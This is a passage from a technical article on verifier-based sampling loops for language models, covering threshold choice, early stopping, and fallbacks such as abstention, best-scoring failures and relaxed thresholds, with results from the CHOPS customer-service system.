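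However, the method's results can depend on which version is used. When choosing thresholds for software patches, a version that allowed the verifier's accuracy to vary between tasks lost 0.33 points, while one that assumed constant accuracy lost 2.36. Automatic selection between the two lost 0.56, which is probably the fairest figure for a new workload. SPLIT also assumes independent candidates, so it can't decide when to revise. Labelling 32 candidates per task is a small pilot if tests supply the labels, but 100 tasks would need 3,200 human judgements if people had to read every output.

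Iyengar also tested a version that replans after each rejection. This version lowers its estimates for the models that have failed, then draws from the model with the highest chance of a correct acceptance per unit of cost. In simulations based on measured programming results, stopping each task at its first accepted program gave about the same success as the fixed plan and used 5 to 25 percent less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved tasks raised success by about half a point. Switching between models added only 0.19 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from stopping at the first acceptance and moving the unused attempts to other tasks, which needs no statistical model.

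### What to return when nothing passes

*Abstention* means returning no answer, or a refusal. It is the safest fallback when a wrong output could do harm, but it also withholds any correct outputs that the classifier rejected. Abstentions may fall mostly on one kind of task, so the average success rate can be high while some users rarely get an answer. Recording the task type with each abstention shows where they are concentrated.

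Returning the *best-scoring failure* suits tasks that a person will finish anyway. An editor may prefer a film review that scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5 to an empty page. The loop should keep the best draft from any round, since the last one may be worse, and return it with its score and the reason it was rejected. A later step could drop the warning and treat the draft as accepted, so software that reads the output should receive the failure as a separate status, not only as a note in the text.

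A *relaxed threshold* accepts weaker outputs as attempts run out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) used one in *CHOPS*, an early customer-service system that answers questions and changes account settings. A prompted language model scores each response from 1 to 10, and the passing score drops each round, for up to five rounds. If every round fails, a model chooses among the earlier answers. The table shows how many of the 206 test requests ended in each round.

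| Round | Correct | Wrong | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 3 | 98 |
| 2 | 23 | 4 | 85 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 36 |

If the system had abstained on the 11 requests that reached the fifth round, it would have given up 4 correct answers and avoided 7 wrong ones. Abstaining would be worthwhile when a wrong answer can change someone's account. The requests left by then were also harder, so the relaxed threshold isn't the only cause of the decline. The counts also don't separate answers that passed from those chosen after every round had failed.

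The two effects reinforce each other. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of thresholds, precision was 93 percent for the strict threshold on the easier tasks and 15 percent for the loose one on the harder tasks. A loop that relaxes its threshold does so when a pass is already least trustworthy, so an output accepted that way should carry the same warning as a failure.
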